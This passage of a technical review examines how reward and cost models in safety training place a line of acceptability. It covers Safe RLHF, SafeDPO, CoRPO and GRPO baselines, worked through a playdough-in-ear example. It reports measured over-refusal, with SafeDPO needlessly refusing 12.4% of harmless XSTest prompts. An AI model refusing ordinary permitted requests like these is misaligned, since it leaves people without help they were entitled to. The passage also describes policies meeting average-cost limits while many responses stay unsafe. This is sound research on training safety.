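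A reward model trained on votes from the whole period would learn a mixture of these standards. A developer could instead give each month its own threshold and estimate it by asking people to judge the same prompts and answers again. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this with unchanged models. For 18 of them, the rejection rate had been rising by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. After subtracting the monthly changes seen in pairs that didn't include the model being measured, only 0.19 points remained. A few hundred repeated judgments a month would be enough to detect a large drift. With 500 judgments and a rejection rate of 20%, the standard error is 1.8 points, so one month's change would be too small to detect, but half a year's would be obvious.

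Arena's line also reflects user satisfaction. A visitor who doesn't know that tweezers can perforate an eardrum has no reason to vote "both are bad". *Arena 140K* contains 128,287 human votes, enough to train Rho and Lee's reward model on real choices. To test the model's zero score, qualified judges could read new responses one at a time and say whether each could be sent. If they accepted about half of the responses that score near zero, on medical questions as well as on jokes, the line learned from the votes would be usable. If they accepted far fewer on medical questions, the developer would need experts' judgments to set the line for those questions.

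## Safety labels as an anchor in reward modelling

Rho and Lee's reward model learned its zero from simulated choices. Two years earlier, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University had trained a model with a meaningful zero on human judgments, using a label for each response instead of an option to reject the whole set. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), they collected three to six responses to each prompt, and crowdworkers labelled each one safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The crowdworkers then compared the responses in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They could label both responses in a pair unsafe and still say which was less harmful. This method is the closest counterpart in AI training to direct anchoring in surveys.

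For the playdough question, a crowdworker could label both the tweezers answer and the shaking answer unsafe and record that the tweezers would do less harm. But the labels cover only harm, so a vague answer that poses no risk counts as safe even if it is useless. The line is therefore lower than one for overall acceptability.

### How the cost model gets its zero

Dai and colleagues train two models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so its zero means nothing. The cost model scores harm, and a higher cost is worse. For a pair in which response w is the more harmful and response l the less harmful, its loss is

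loss = log(1 + e^−(C(w) − C(l))) + log(1 + e^−s(w)C(w)) + log(1 + e^−s(l)C(l))

Here C is the cost, and s is +1 for a response with an "unsafe" label and −1 for one with a "safe" label. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the comparison. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 2.1 to the shaking answer and 1.0 to the tweezers answer, and both are labelled "unsafe". The comparison adds 0.29 to the loss, and the labels add 0.12 and 0.31 respectively. If both costs were 3 lower, the comparison would still add 0.29, but the labels would add 1.24 and 2.13. The labels therefore train the model to keep both costs above zero, which comparisons alone cannot do.

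Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are comparisons too. They imagine a virtual response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero, like the imaginary item in anchored best-worst scaling. The probability that a response y is more harmful than this one follows the Rasch formula with its threshold at zero:

P(y is more harmful than the virtual response) = 1 / (1 + e^−C(y))

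The loss for an "unsafe" label is the negative logarithm of this probability. A "safe" label likewise counts as a comparison in which the virtual response is more harmful.

Nobody has to write the virtual response, so the developer doesn't need to find a borderline reference for every prompt. Each prompt's virtual response has a cost of zero, which puts the costs of answers to different prompts on a common scale. But the position of the line then depends entirely on how crowdworkers apply the 14 categories, and they found the task hard. They agreed with one another 66.5% of the time on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness, which was still higher than the 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

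### A penalty that adjusts itself

During reinforcement learning, the policy should earn as much reward for helpfulness as possible while its average cost stays below a limit. Dai and colleagues combine the two scores into R − λC, where R is the reward and λ is a penalty weight. After each step they update the weight with

log λ(new) = log λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost + d)

λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, which gives harm more weight, and falls when the policy is comfortably within the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. The constant α sets how fast λ adjusts, and d lets the developer require an average cost below zero.

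Suppose a harmful but detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. The harmful answer outscores the refusal 2 to 1 when λ is 0.5, but the refusal outscores the harmful answer 2 to 1 when λ is 1. The zero of the cost scale matters because it determines when λ stops rising, whereas a constant added to every reward would cancel against the baseline.

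### Averages that hide unsafe responses

Dai and colleagues first set the goal that every response should have a cost of at most zero. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible response. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting weakness "safety compensation". In their example, a policy gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies the limit, although half the answers are unsafe. A policy can also lower its average by making already safe refusals even more cautious.

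Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *SafeDPO* that suggest this happens in practice. They scored responses with a cost model very similar to the one that Safe RLHF uses in training. The Safe RLHF policy had an average cost of −11.8, far below the line, yet 8.75% of its responses were above it. A policy trained with their own method had a higher average cost, −7.7, but only 4% of its responses were unsafe.

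Peng and colleagues replace the cost in the penalty with max(C, 0), so that a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. Costs of −10 and 5 then average 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the penalty weight keeps rising. The algorithm trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones. In one experiment, the starting policy already met the average limit, but nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not improve safety, while training with the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

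Other researchers have changed the limit in different ways. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the method HC-RLHF adds a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a constraint to each training example during supervised fine-tuning.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

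Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023 that gave harmful answers to about half of their prompts. They ran the procedure three times, collecting new responses and judgments each round. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 238 Elo points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would win about 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on harmlessness and 89% on helpfulness.

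Some of the gain in safety might have come without the cost model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that a policy trained only for helpfulness beat its starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. Safe RLHF did so in 76.5%, so the cost model and its limit appear to add a good deal. (The method that the paper proposes reached 82.1%.)

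The cost model was less accurate at classifying responses as safe or unsafe once the prompts became harder. It classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Its accuracy at ranking pairs stayed between 74% and 76%. A likely reason is that the later rounds contained more borderline cases, which lower classification accuracy more than ranking accuracy.

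Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cost model needs both comparisons and safety labels. When they used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, which suggests that the comparisons give the policy useful information about degrees of harm. Without the labels, the cost scale has no zero to guide adjustments to the penalty weight λ, so λ has to stay fixed. They tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable penalty. This second test removes the labels and the adjustment together, so it doesn't show whether labels would help with a fixed weight.

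### Can comparisons push a safe response across the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that combining the two kinds of data can misplace the line. Their example has two safe responses, one slightly worse than the other. In the playdough case, these could be two answers that send the parent to a doctor and are identical except that only one warns against removing the playdough. The answer with the warning has a fixed cost of −0.9. Crowdworkers label the answer without the warning safe but always judge it the more harmful of the two.

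The comparisons push the incomplete answer's cost up, away from −0.9, and the labels push it down, below zero. If there are r comparisons for every label, the cost c settles where the two forces balance:

1 / (1 + e^−c) = r / (1 + e^(c + 0.9))

With two comparisons per label, the solution is about +0.1, so the cost model would classify a safe answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues say that as few as five responses produce this ratio, because they form ten pairs but have only five labels. Larger sets make the imbalance worse.

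The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't seem to describe Safe RLHF. In the published loss, each pair contributes one comparison term and a label term for each response, so a response's label is counted once for every pair it appears in. The incomplete answer therefore has one label term per comparison. With r = 1, the equation gives c = −0.45, halfway between the complete answer and the line.

The same reasoning covers larger sets, provided that crowdworkers never judge a safe response more harmful than an unsafe one. Suppose the safe response with the highest cost had a positive cost. Each of its labels would push the cost down with a force above 0.5. Each comparison with another safe response would push it up with a force of at most 0.5, since no other safe response has a higher cost. Comparisons with unsafe responses would also push it down. The cost would therefore fall until it was no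 longer positive. A real network cannot set each response's cost independently, so it can still make mistakes, but the loss itself doesn't force safe responses to have positive costs.

Kim and colleagues' results support this. If comparisons regularly pushed safe responses over the line, the cost model would find far fewer safe responses than people do. Instead, the shares nearly match:

| Policy | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to people |
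|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 45% | 43% |
| Safe RLHF | 91% | 93% |
| SafeDPO | 96% | 94% |

The people judged only two responses to each of 100 questions, and equal shares can hide disagreements about individual responses. Still, an error as large as the one Pandit and colleagues describe should have been visible.

On other prompts, the cost model's line was badly wrong. Pandit and colleagues collected 1,000 Safe RLHF responses to prompts that included role-play, indirect requests and attempts to bypass safety training. The cost model accepted 94 of them, although human experts judged at least 714 safe. It rejected one response that refused to help someone obtain government data and warned that social engineering is dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues think the model reacts to such words regardless of context. That explains the errors better than the weighting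 does, because the weighting was the same when the cost model agreed with people.

### Weighting labels and comparisons

The objection still matters to a developer who combines the data differently. If each label counts only once, a response in a set of five can have up to four comparisons per label. In the example, the incomplete answer would end up at these costs:

| Comparisons per label | Cost of the incomplete answer |
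|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | +0.12 |
| 4 | +0.70 |

The answer crosses the line at a ratio of about 1.7. A developer can avoid this by counting each label once for every comparison in which its response appears, as the Safe RLHF loss does. But repeating a label doesn't make it more reliable. If one careless crowdworker labels the tweezers answer safe, repeating that label will keep a dangerous answer below the line. Labels from several people would be better, particularly for responses near zero.

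A deeper cause of the imbalance is that unanimous comparisons imply a large difference in cost under the Bradley-Terry model, even though everyone may agree that omitting the warning makes an answer only slightly worse. A separate noise constant for comparisons, like the one Mikhailiuk and colleagues estimated for image ratings, would allow for this. If comparisons were three times as sensitive to differences in cost as labels are, the incomplete answer would stay just below the line even with two comparisons per label.

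Pandit and colleagues instead drop the comparisons and train a cost model on 2,500 responses with safety labels. The model accepted 786 of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, and the experts agreed in 714 of these cases. They also replace the adjustable penalty with a fixed weight that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the resulting policy's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win.

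This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier makes a poor cost model. However, the new method also uses different labelled data and a different penalty, so the improvement could come from either. Pandit and colleagues list separating these effects as future work.

Despite its name, the method certifies only the average cost across responses. But its costs run from 0 to 1, and because none can be negative, safe responses can offset harmful ones only to a limited extent. If the average is 0.05, at most 10% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more. An average on Safe RLHF's unbounded scale gives no such guarantee.

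### Training directly on the labels

Several methods use safety labels without reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) train a reward model and a cost model, then use them to relabel the preference pairs. The response with the higher value of reward minus λ times cost tends to become the preferred one, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs. With λ at 0.4, the policy had an average reward of 4.26, compared with 0.39 for the first-round Safe RLHF model, and an average cost of −0.58, which met the limit of zero. The costs varied so widely that, if their distribution was roughly symmetric, nearly half the responses were unsafe.

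Relabelling doesn't solve the problem of lesser-evil responses either. If the tweezers and shaking answers are equally helpful, the tweezers answer has the higher R − λC for any positive λ, so DPO will usually train on it as the chosen response.

SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues' method, needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. It starts from helpfulness comparisons and changes them according to the safety labels:

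| Labels | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|
| The more helpful response is safe | Keeps the pair |
| The more helpful response is unsafe, the other safe | Swaps chosen and rejected |
| Both are unsafe | Discards the pair |

It then applies the DPO loss, with an optional margin that widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses. The playdough pair would disappear from the data, so DPO would never train on the tweezers answer as "chosen".

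Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the same loss by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every unsafe response. Their derivation helps explain why SafeDPO discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. The penalty applies to both responses and cancels from the difference, so the less bad response stays ahead however large the penalty is. A penalty can help only when an unsafe response is paired with a safe one.

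Discarding lesser-evil pairs does little for safety by itself. Kim and colleagues removed every pair with an unsafe winner from the helpfulness data, without swapping any. On prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, the share of safe responses rose from 38.6% with ordinary DPO to only 50.5%, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. Adding the margin to the filtered data raised the share to 62.1%. SafeDPO was already much safer than that without a margin, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the swapped pairs. These train the policy to prefer a safe response to a more helpful unsafe one, while filtering only removes the pairs that favour an unsafe response.

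The method therefore needs some safe responses for comparison. If each response to a prompt has a 10% chance of being safe, 81% of random pairs contain two unsafe responses and only 18% contain one of each, so SafeDPO would discard most of the data on the prompts where the policy does worst. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that the original model has at least some minimum probability of giving a safe response to each prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always possible. A developer could make the assumption more realistic by adding a safe refusal or an expert's answer to sets in which every response is unsafe.

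The labels can also make a policy too cautious. Kim and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses:

| Method | Needless refusals | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO with unsafe winners removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
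| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO avoided all 31 of the unsafe responses that Safe RLHF gave, but it wholly or partly refused 31 harmless prompts, while Safe RLHF refused eight. This trade-off may be good for questions about weapons, but a refusal leaves a parent with an urgent medical question worse off.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to improve the balance by giving more weight to pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. On two small models, their version was both safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO when scored by Safe RLHF's own evaluation models. On the smaller model, a penalty of 30 worked best, and penalties of 40 or more reduced both safety and helpfulness.

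A better penalty can't fully correct the caution, because a needless refusal is still labelled "safe". The helpfulness comparisons count against it only when the policy's other responses are better, and they don't show whether any response is helpful enough. Crowdworkers could add a second label that does. Kim and colleagues' human evaluators already judged each response both as safe or unsafe and as helpful or unhelpful, and rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe but only 49.9% helpful. Many of the unhelpful ones were presumably proper refusals of harmful requests, so a developer would need to apply the second label to harmless prompts, where a refusal does fall below the line of acceptability.

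## What training does with scores below the line

Suppose a developer has good labels and trains a reward model whose zero lies exactly on the acceptability line, so the tweezers answer now has a negative score. Training on these scores can still make that answer more common, because the standard methods use the differences between scores, regardless of their signs.

### The position of zero cancels

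In the usual form of RLHF, the policy should earn as much reward as possible while staying close to the starting model. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the policy that maximises the result:

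π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x,y) is the reward, π₀ is the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to prompt x multiplies each numerator by e^(c/β). Z(x) is the sum of the numerators, so it changes by the same factor and the policy stays the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose the starting model answers the playdough question in three ways. It recommends shaking 60% of the time, tweezers 39% of the time, and leaving the playdough alone and seeing a doctor 1% of the time. With β at 1, different rewards lead to these policies:

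| Rewards for shaking, tweezers and doctor | Shaking | Tweezers | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| −2, −1, +1 | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| −1, −1, +1 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| −7, −6, +1 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

With rewards of −2, −1 and +1, training raises the probability of the tweezers answer from 39% to 57%, even though its reward is negative. Adding 3 to every reward makes all three positive but doesn't change the result of training.

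The line affects training once the developer uses it to change the gaps between rewards. In the last row, each response below the line loses a further 5 points, and the doctor answer rises to 95%. In the row above it, the developer gives every unacceptable response the same reward. The tweezers answer becomes slightly less common, but the policy recommends shaking 56% of the time instead of 32%, because choosing the smaller injury no longer earns a higher reward.

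A large penalty works only if the starting model has some chance of giving an acceptable answer. If the doctor answer had started at a probability of one in 10,000, the penalty of 5 would have raised it only to about 15%.

β matters too. Halving it to 0.5 would raise the probability of the doctor answer to 54% with the original rewards. Vojnovic and Yun mention a default of 0.04 in a widely used library for GRPO. GRPO's penalty works somewhat differently, but in the formula above a β that small would give the doctor answer almost all of the probability. However, the formula describes where training ends if it runs long enough. At the start, only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain the doctor answer. From the other groups, the policy can learn only that tweezers beat shaking.

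DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, and the constant also cancels from its loss, as the formula in *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, which removes any constant added to the whole group. Four unacceptable responses with rewards of −3, −2, −2 and −1 therefore get the same advantages (−1, 0, 0 and +1) as four acceptable ones with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3.

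Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as many implementations do, also weakens penalties. In a group with rewards of −2, −1, −1 and +1, the acceptable response has an advantage of 1.61. Subtracting a penalty of 5 from the other three rewards raises that advantage only to 1.72. Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, dividing this way gives the better response an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever their rewards. A penalty for falling below the line would then have no effect, because an acceptable response already scores higher than an unacceptable one.

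### Raising the baseline to the line

Garg and colleagues propose a direct repair called Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO). It uses the group mean as the baseline unless the mean falls below a threshold of correctness, in which case it uses the threshold:

baseline = max(threshold, group mean)

With the threshold at zero, a response with a negative reward can never have a positive advantage:

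| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages | CoRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −2, −1 | −1, 0, 0, +1 | −3, −2, −2, −1 |
| −2, −1, −1, +1 | −1.25, −0.25, −0.25, +1.75 | −2, −1, −1, +1 |
| −1, 1, 2, 2 | −2, 0, +1, +1 | −2, 0, +1, +1 |

Once a group's mean is above the threshold, CoRPO is the same as GRPO, so good responses still compete with one another.

Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO on a model that checks answers instead of writing them. They trained Qwen3-8B to read a question with two proposed solutions and rate each one −2, −1, 1 or 2. The model earned 1 point for rating the correct solution at least 3 higher than the wrong one and 0.5 for rating it 1 or 2 higher. It lost 1 point for rating them equally or rating the wrong one slightly higher, and 2 points for rating the wrong one higher by a larger margin.

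In one example, the model rated the correct solution −1 and the wrong one 1, for a reward of −1. The mean reward for its group of attempts was −1.125, so GRPO gave this mistake an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO gave it −1. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all attempts failed but still received a positive advantage.

The effect on the finished models was small. These are average accuracies over 16 attempts at each problem:

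| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other subject. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalises better, which may be right, but the differences are at most 1.6 points and have no error bars. CoRPO stopped reinforcing failures in the subject it was trained on, so if reinforcing them were a serious problem for GRPO, we might expect CoRPO to do better there.

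Garg and colleagues advise setting the threshold near the point where a well-calibrated reward would separate correct from incorrect answers, and near the model's average reward on tasks of medium difficulty. The second criterion makes the threshold depend on what the current model can do, but for medical advice, a developer would presumably want it to depend only on what is safe for patients.

### Does the baseline change what the policy learns?

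A classical result in reinforcement learning suggests that positive advantages for failures matter less than they seem to. Write ∇ for the direction in which a change to the model's parameters increases a quantity fastest. With a baseline b, the average update is

Σ π(y) · (r(y) − b) · ∇log π(y) = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) − b · ∇Σ π(y)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the parameters can alter their sum, and the last term is zero. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the response therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

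Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply this to GRPO in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. When a response's reward depends only on that response, subtracting the group mean reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update. Because the mean includes the response's own reward, subtracting it also shrinks the average update by an eighth in a group of eight.

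In the playdough example, suppose the baseline is fixed at zero, so that every sampled tweezers answer has an advantage of −1. A language model computes probabilities from scores called logits, and we can treat each of the three answers as having one logit. When the policy samples the tweezers answer, the update changes the tweezers logit by the advantage times 0.61, which is 1 minus the answer's probability. When the policy samples another answer, the update changes the tweezers logit by that other answer's advantage times −0.39.

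| Sampled answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in tweezers logit | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking | 0.60 | −2 | +0.78 | +0.468 |
| Tweezers | 0.39 | −1 | −0.61 | −0.238 |
| Doctor | 0.01 | +1 | −0.39 | −0.004 |

The total is +0.226, so the tweezers answer becomes more likely on average even though training punishes it every time it appears. Punishing the shaking answer adds more probability to the tweezers answer than punishing the tweezers answer itself removes. Using the policy's mean reward of −1.58 as the baseline would alter the individual changes but not the total.

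CoRPO's baseline is constant until the group mean passes the threshold, and then it rises with the mean. But raising one response's reward by 1 raises the mean of eight responses by only 1/8, so the baseline rises by at most that much. Subtracting it therefore leaves, on average, at least seven eighths of the reward gap between a bad response and a worse one. CoRPO still favours the less bad response, at least in the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

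Averages like these can predict the results of real training. Gao and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B choose among four options and calculated the probabilities that different training methods should produce. In each of the 12 runs with an exact prediction, the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities added up to at most 0.018.

Any benefit from CoRPO must then come from how a real run differs from the average update. One difference is that a real run uses a limited number of samples, and each update changes what the policy samples next. If GRPO happens to reinforce a particular failure, the next batch will probably contain more of it. Garg and colleagues argue that this can lock in early mistakes, whereas punishing a response too harshly at least leaves room to explore others. They used 128 attempts per task to estimate the true mean reward and found that GRPO's baseline was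 too low in nearly half the groups. CoRPO avoided this on medium and hard tasks, but its baselines were often too high.

Clipping is another departure from the average. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a response's probability up or down once it has moved by a set amount since the policy sampled it, and the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. Changing the baseline therefore changes which updates the algorithm clips. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, clipping had little effect on where training ended, even with eight passes over each batch.

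The remaining possibility is that the reward or the baseline depends on the rest of the group. The effect of the baseline's dependence is small in CoRPO, but the effect can be large when the rewards depend on the group. Gao and colleagues, who mainly study bonuses for varied answers, trained a model with groups of two to match the spread of human opinion on survey questions. GRPO raised the model's squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, whereas an estimator that corrects for the dependence reduced it to 0.08.

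The same kind of dependence can arise when a developer has an AI judge compare the responses in a group and rewards each one for the share of the others it beats. The average reward is then always one half, whether the responses are excellent or dangerous. This removes the acceptability line before any baseline is applied, so CoRPO couldn't restore it. To preserve the line, the reward model or judge would have to score each response against a standard outside the group.

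### When every sampled response fails

A fixed baseline can make a large practical difference when rewards are simply pass or fail, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, instead give every correct response +1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the group. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems for 200 steps, starting from an accuracy of 25.5%:

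| Group size | Group mean as baseline | Fixed advantages of +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

With groups of four, the worst of seven runs with fixed advantages (64.6%) was far better than the best run with the group mean (30.6%). In one run with the group mean, all four responses failed in 55% of the groups and all four succeeded in another 15%, so 70% of the groups provided no signal.

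This is consistent with the result about averages. Nie and colleagues calculate that at a typical success rate the fixed advantages make the average update about 1.4 times as long, and that both methods point in the same direction for any one prompt. The longer update probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, because another fixed-threshold method with a shorter average update than GRPO's still reached 45.9%. The fact that most groups contribute something seems to matter more. Larger groups also solve most of the problem, since they more often contain both successes and failures.

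Pass-or-fail rewards don't distinguish a lesser evil from a greater one, so these experiments can't show whether a fixed baseline stops training from favouring the lesser evil. They do raise the question of what a policy learns when training punishes every response it samples. Nie and colleagues prove that punishing all the responses in failed groups raises the chance of success on average, by shifting probability from failures to successes, provided that the chance of success is already above zero.

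The size of this effect depends on how likely success already is. In the simplified model with one logit per answer, the push towards an answer with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). An answer that starts at one in a million gets a push about 10,000 times weaker than one that starts at 1%. When Nie and colleagues sampled responses before training, 57.5% of the prompts produced no correct answer. Some of these prompts may have had a small chance of success, but punishing wrong answers would be a slow way to find a correct one.

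The probability taken from a punished response goes mostly to other responses that the model already favours. As *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* points out, punishing a response doesn't specify what should replace it. Suppose the policy recommends shaking 50% of the time, tweezers 30%, other home remedies such as cotton swabs 18%, and a doctor 2%. If training eliminates the first two and the others keep their proportions, the policy will recommend another home remedy 90% of the time and a doctor 10% of the time. Punishing the other home remedies as well would help, but a real model can give dangerous advice in countless ways, and training would have to find and punish many of them.

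The same study measured whether training updates moved the model towards the responses it eventually gave. In PPO and GRPO, reinforcement consistently did so and punishment consistently moved it away. This suggests that punishment kept the model exploring while reinforcement determined where it settled. Nie and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their training method mainly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, raising the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 11.9 points but the chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts by only 2.2.

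### Do pairs of bad responses do harm?

In DPO, the developer chooses the pairs in advance and can leave out those in which both responses are bad. Experiments by He and colleagues seem to support doing so. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9, built sets of 30,000 pairs, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set. The chosen responses scored at least 8 in one set and at most 6 in another, but the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses had the same distribution in both. The model trained on the higher-scoring set did 9.35 points better on average across several benchmarks.

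That difference is large, but it is between good pairs and bad ones, so it doesn't show whether bad pairs are worse than no pairs. The low-scoring pairs may still have improved the model by a smaller amount. A developer would also be choosing between high-scoring pairs and an ordinary mixture, where the benefit seems to be smaller. When He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, requiring higher scores raised the average from 42.60 to 43.96. A response that scores 6 out of 9 may also be acceptable.

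Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reach a different conclusion. They trained two models on 2,000 pairs of high-scoring responses or 2,000 pairs of low-scoring ones, then measured how often each model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's:

| Model | High-scoring pairs | Low-scoring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.34% | 7.58% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.42% | 1.93% |

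The results for the two models go in opposite directions, and the differences are small enough to be noise. Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality matters much less than the gap between the responses.

The two studies don't really conflict, because they asked different questions. He and colleagues changed the level of quality but kept the gaps between responses, so the model could learn something from every set. Pang and colleagues used pairs in which both responses had the same score, so that the gap couldn't affect the result. But without a gap, the "chosen" label is close to arbitrary, and a model would probably learn little from 2,000 such pairs at any level of quality. Their test therefore can't show whether training does damage when one response is clearly less harmful, as in pairs like the tweezers and shaking answers.

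### The case for keeping lesser-evil comparisons

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide the best evidence that comparisons between poor responses can be useful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs written entirely by weaker models. Its average benchmark score was 63.9 before training, 56.1 after it was trained to imitate the chosen responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs instead.

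They then tried this on a larger scale with the model that He and colleagues had used. Every chosen response came from a model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected one from a model with 1.5 billion. The trained model matched Tülu 3, which started from the same model but was trained on responses that came from much stronger models and were judged by GPT-4o.

This works because flaws that both responses share largely cancel. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple statistical model. The difference between two teachers can point in the right direction even if both are misleading. The tweezers and shaking answers both wrongly tell the parent to remove the playdough at home. Comparing them mainly teaches the policy to avoid the greater injury, and has little effect on whether it repeats the shared mistake.

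Geng and colleagues find that the chosen response must not be much worse than what the model already produces, but above that level the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most. This could help explain He and colleagues' result, if many of their low-scoring responses were well below what the model could already do. It also suggests that lesser-evil comparisons are most useful for a weak policy, since a policy that already sends most parents to a doctor has little to learn from the tweezers response.

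Training on comparisons pushes a model in a direction without setting how far it should go. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After they trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it wrote 81. In the playdough case, a policy that learns to prefer gentler treatment might go on to recommend leaving the ear alone, while one that learns to prefer precise tools might recommend a hook. Including an acceptable response in the data would make the policy more likely to learn the preference for gentler treatment.

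The weak responses in these experiments were less capable rather than dangerous, and the benchmarks mostly measured skills such as mathematics and following instructions. We don't know whether training a model to prefer one dangerous answer to another improves safety in the same way.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer who knows that both playdough answers are unacceptable has several options:

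| Remedy | What it requires | Effect on the tweezers answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Acceptability labels | None |
| Add a response that beats both | An acceptable response | Loses to the new response but still beats shaking |
| Rewrite the winner | Someone who can correct it | Loses to its corrected version |
| Penalise responses below the line | Labels and an acceptable response to compare | Falls further behind acceptable responses |
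| Train on good and bad labels | Labels for single responses | Becomes less likely, as does shaking |

Dropping the pair is the simplest option, but it leaves the policy recommending shaking 60% of the time unless other prompts teach it something better. In the SafeDPO experiments, removing every pair with an unsafe winner improved safety only modestly. Dropping makes more sense when a later step would train the policy to imitate the chosen response. Pang and colleagues' own method does this when the two responses have similar scores, and it improved on DPO in several tests. If the tweezers and shaking answers had similar scores, the method would teach the tweezers advice directly. The developer should exclude pairs whose chosen response is below the line from the imitation step, even if DPO still uses them.

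Adding an acceptable response deals with the problem more directly. Suppose annotators prefer the doctor answer to the tweezers 95% of the time, and the tweezers to the shaking 75% of the time. Under the formula for the best policy, the probability of the doctor answer rises from 1% to 24% with β at 1, and to 89% with β at 0.5. The comparison between the two bad answers can stay in the data, because training now also rewards the doctor answer more than the tweezers.

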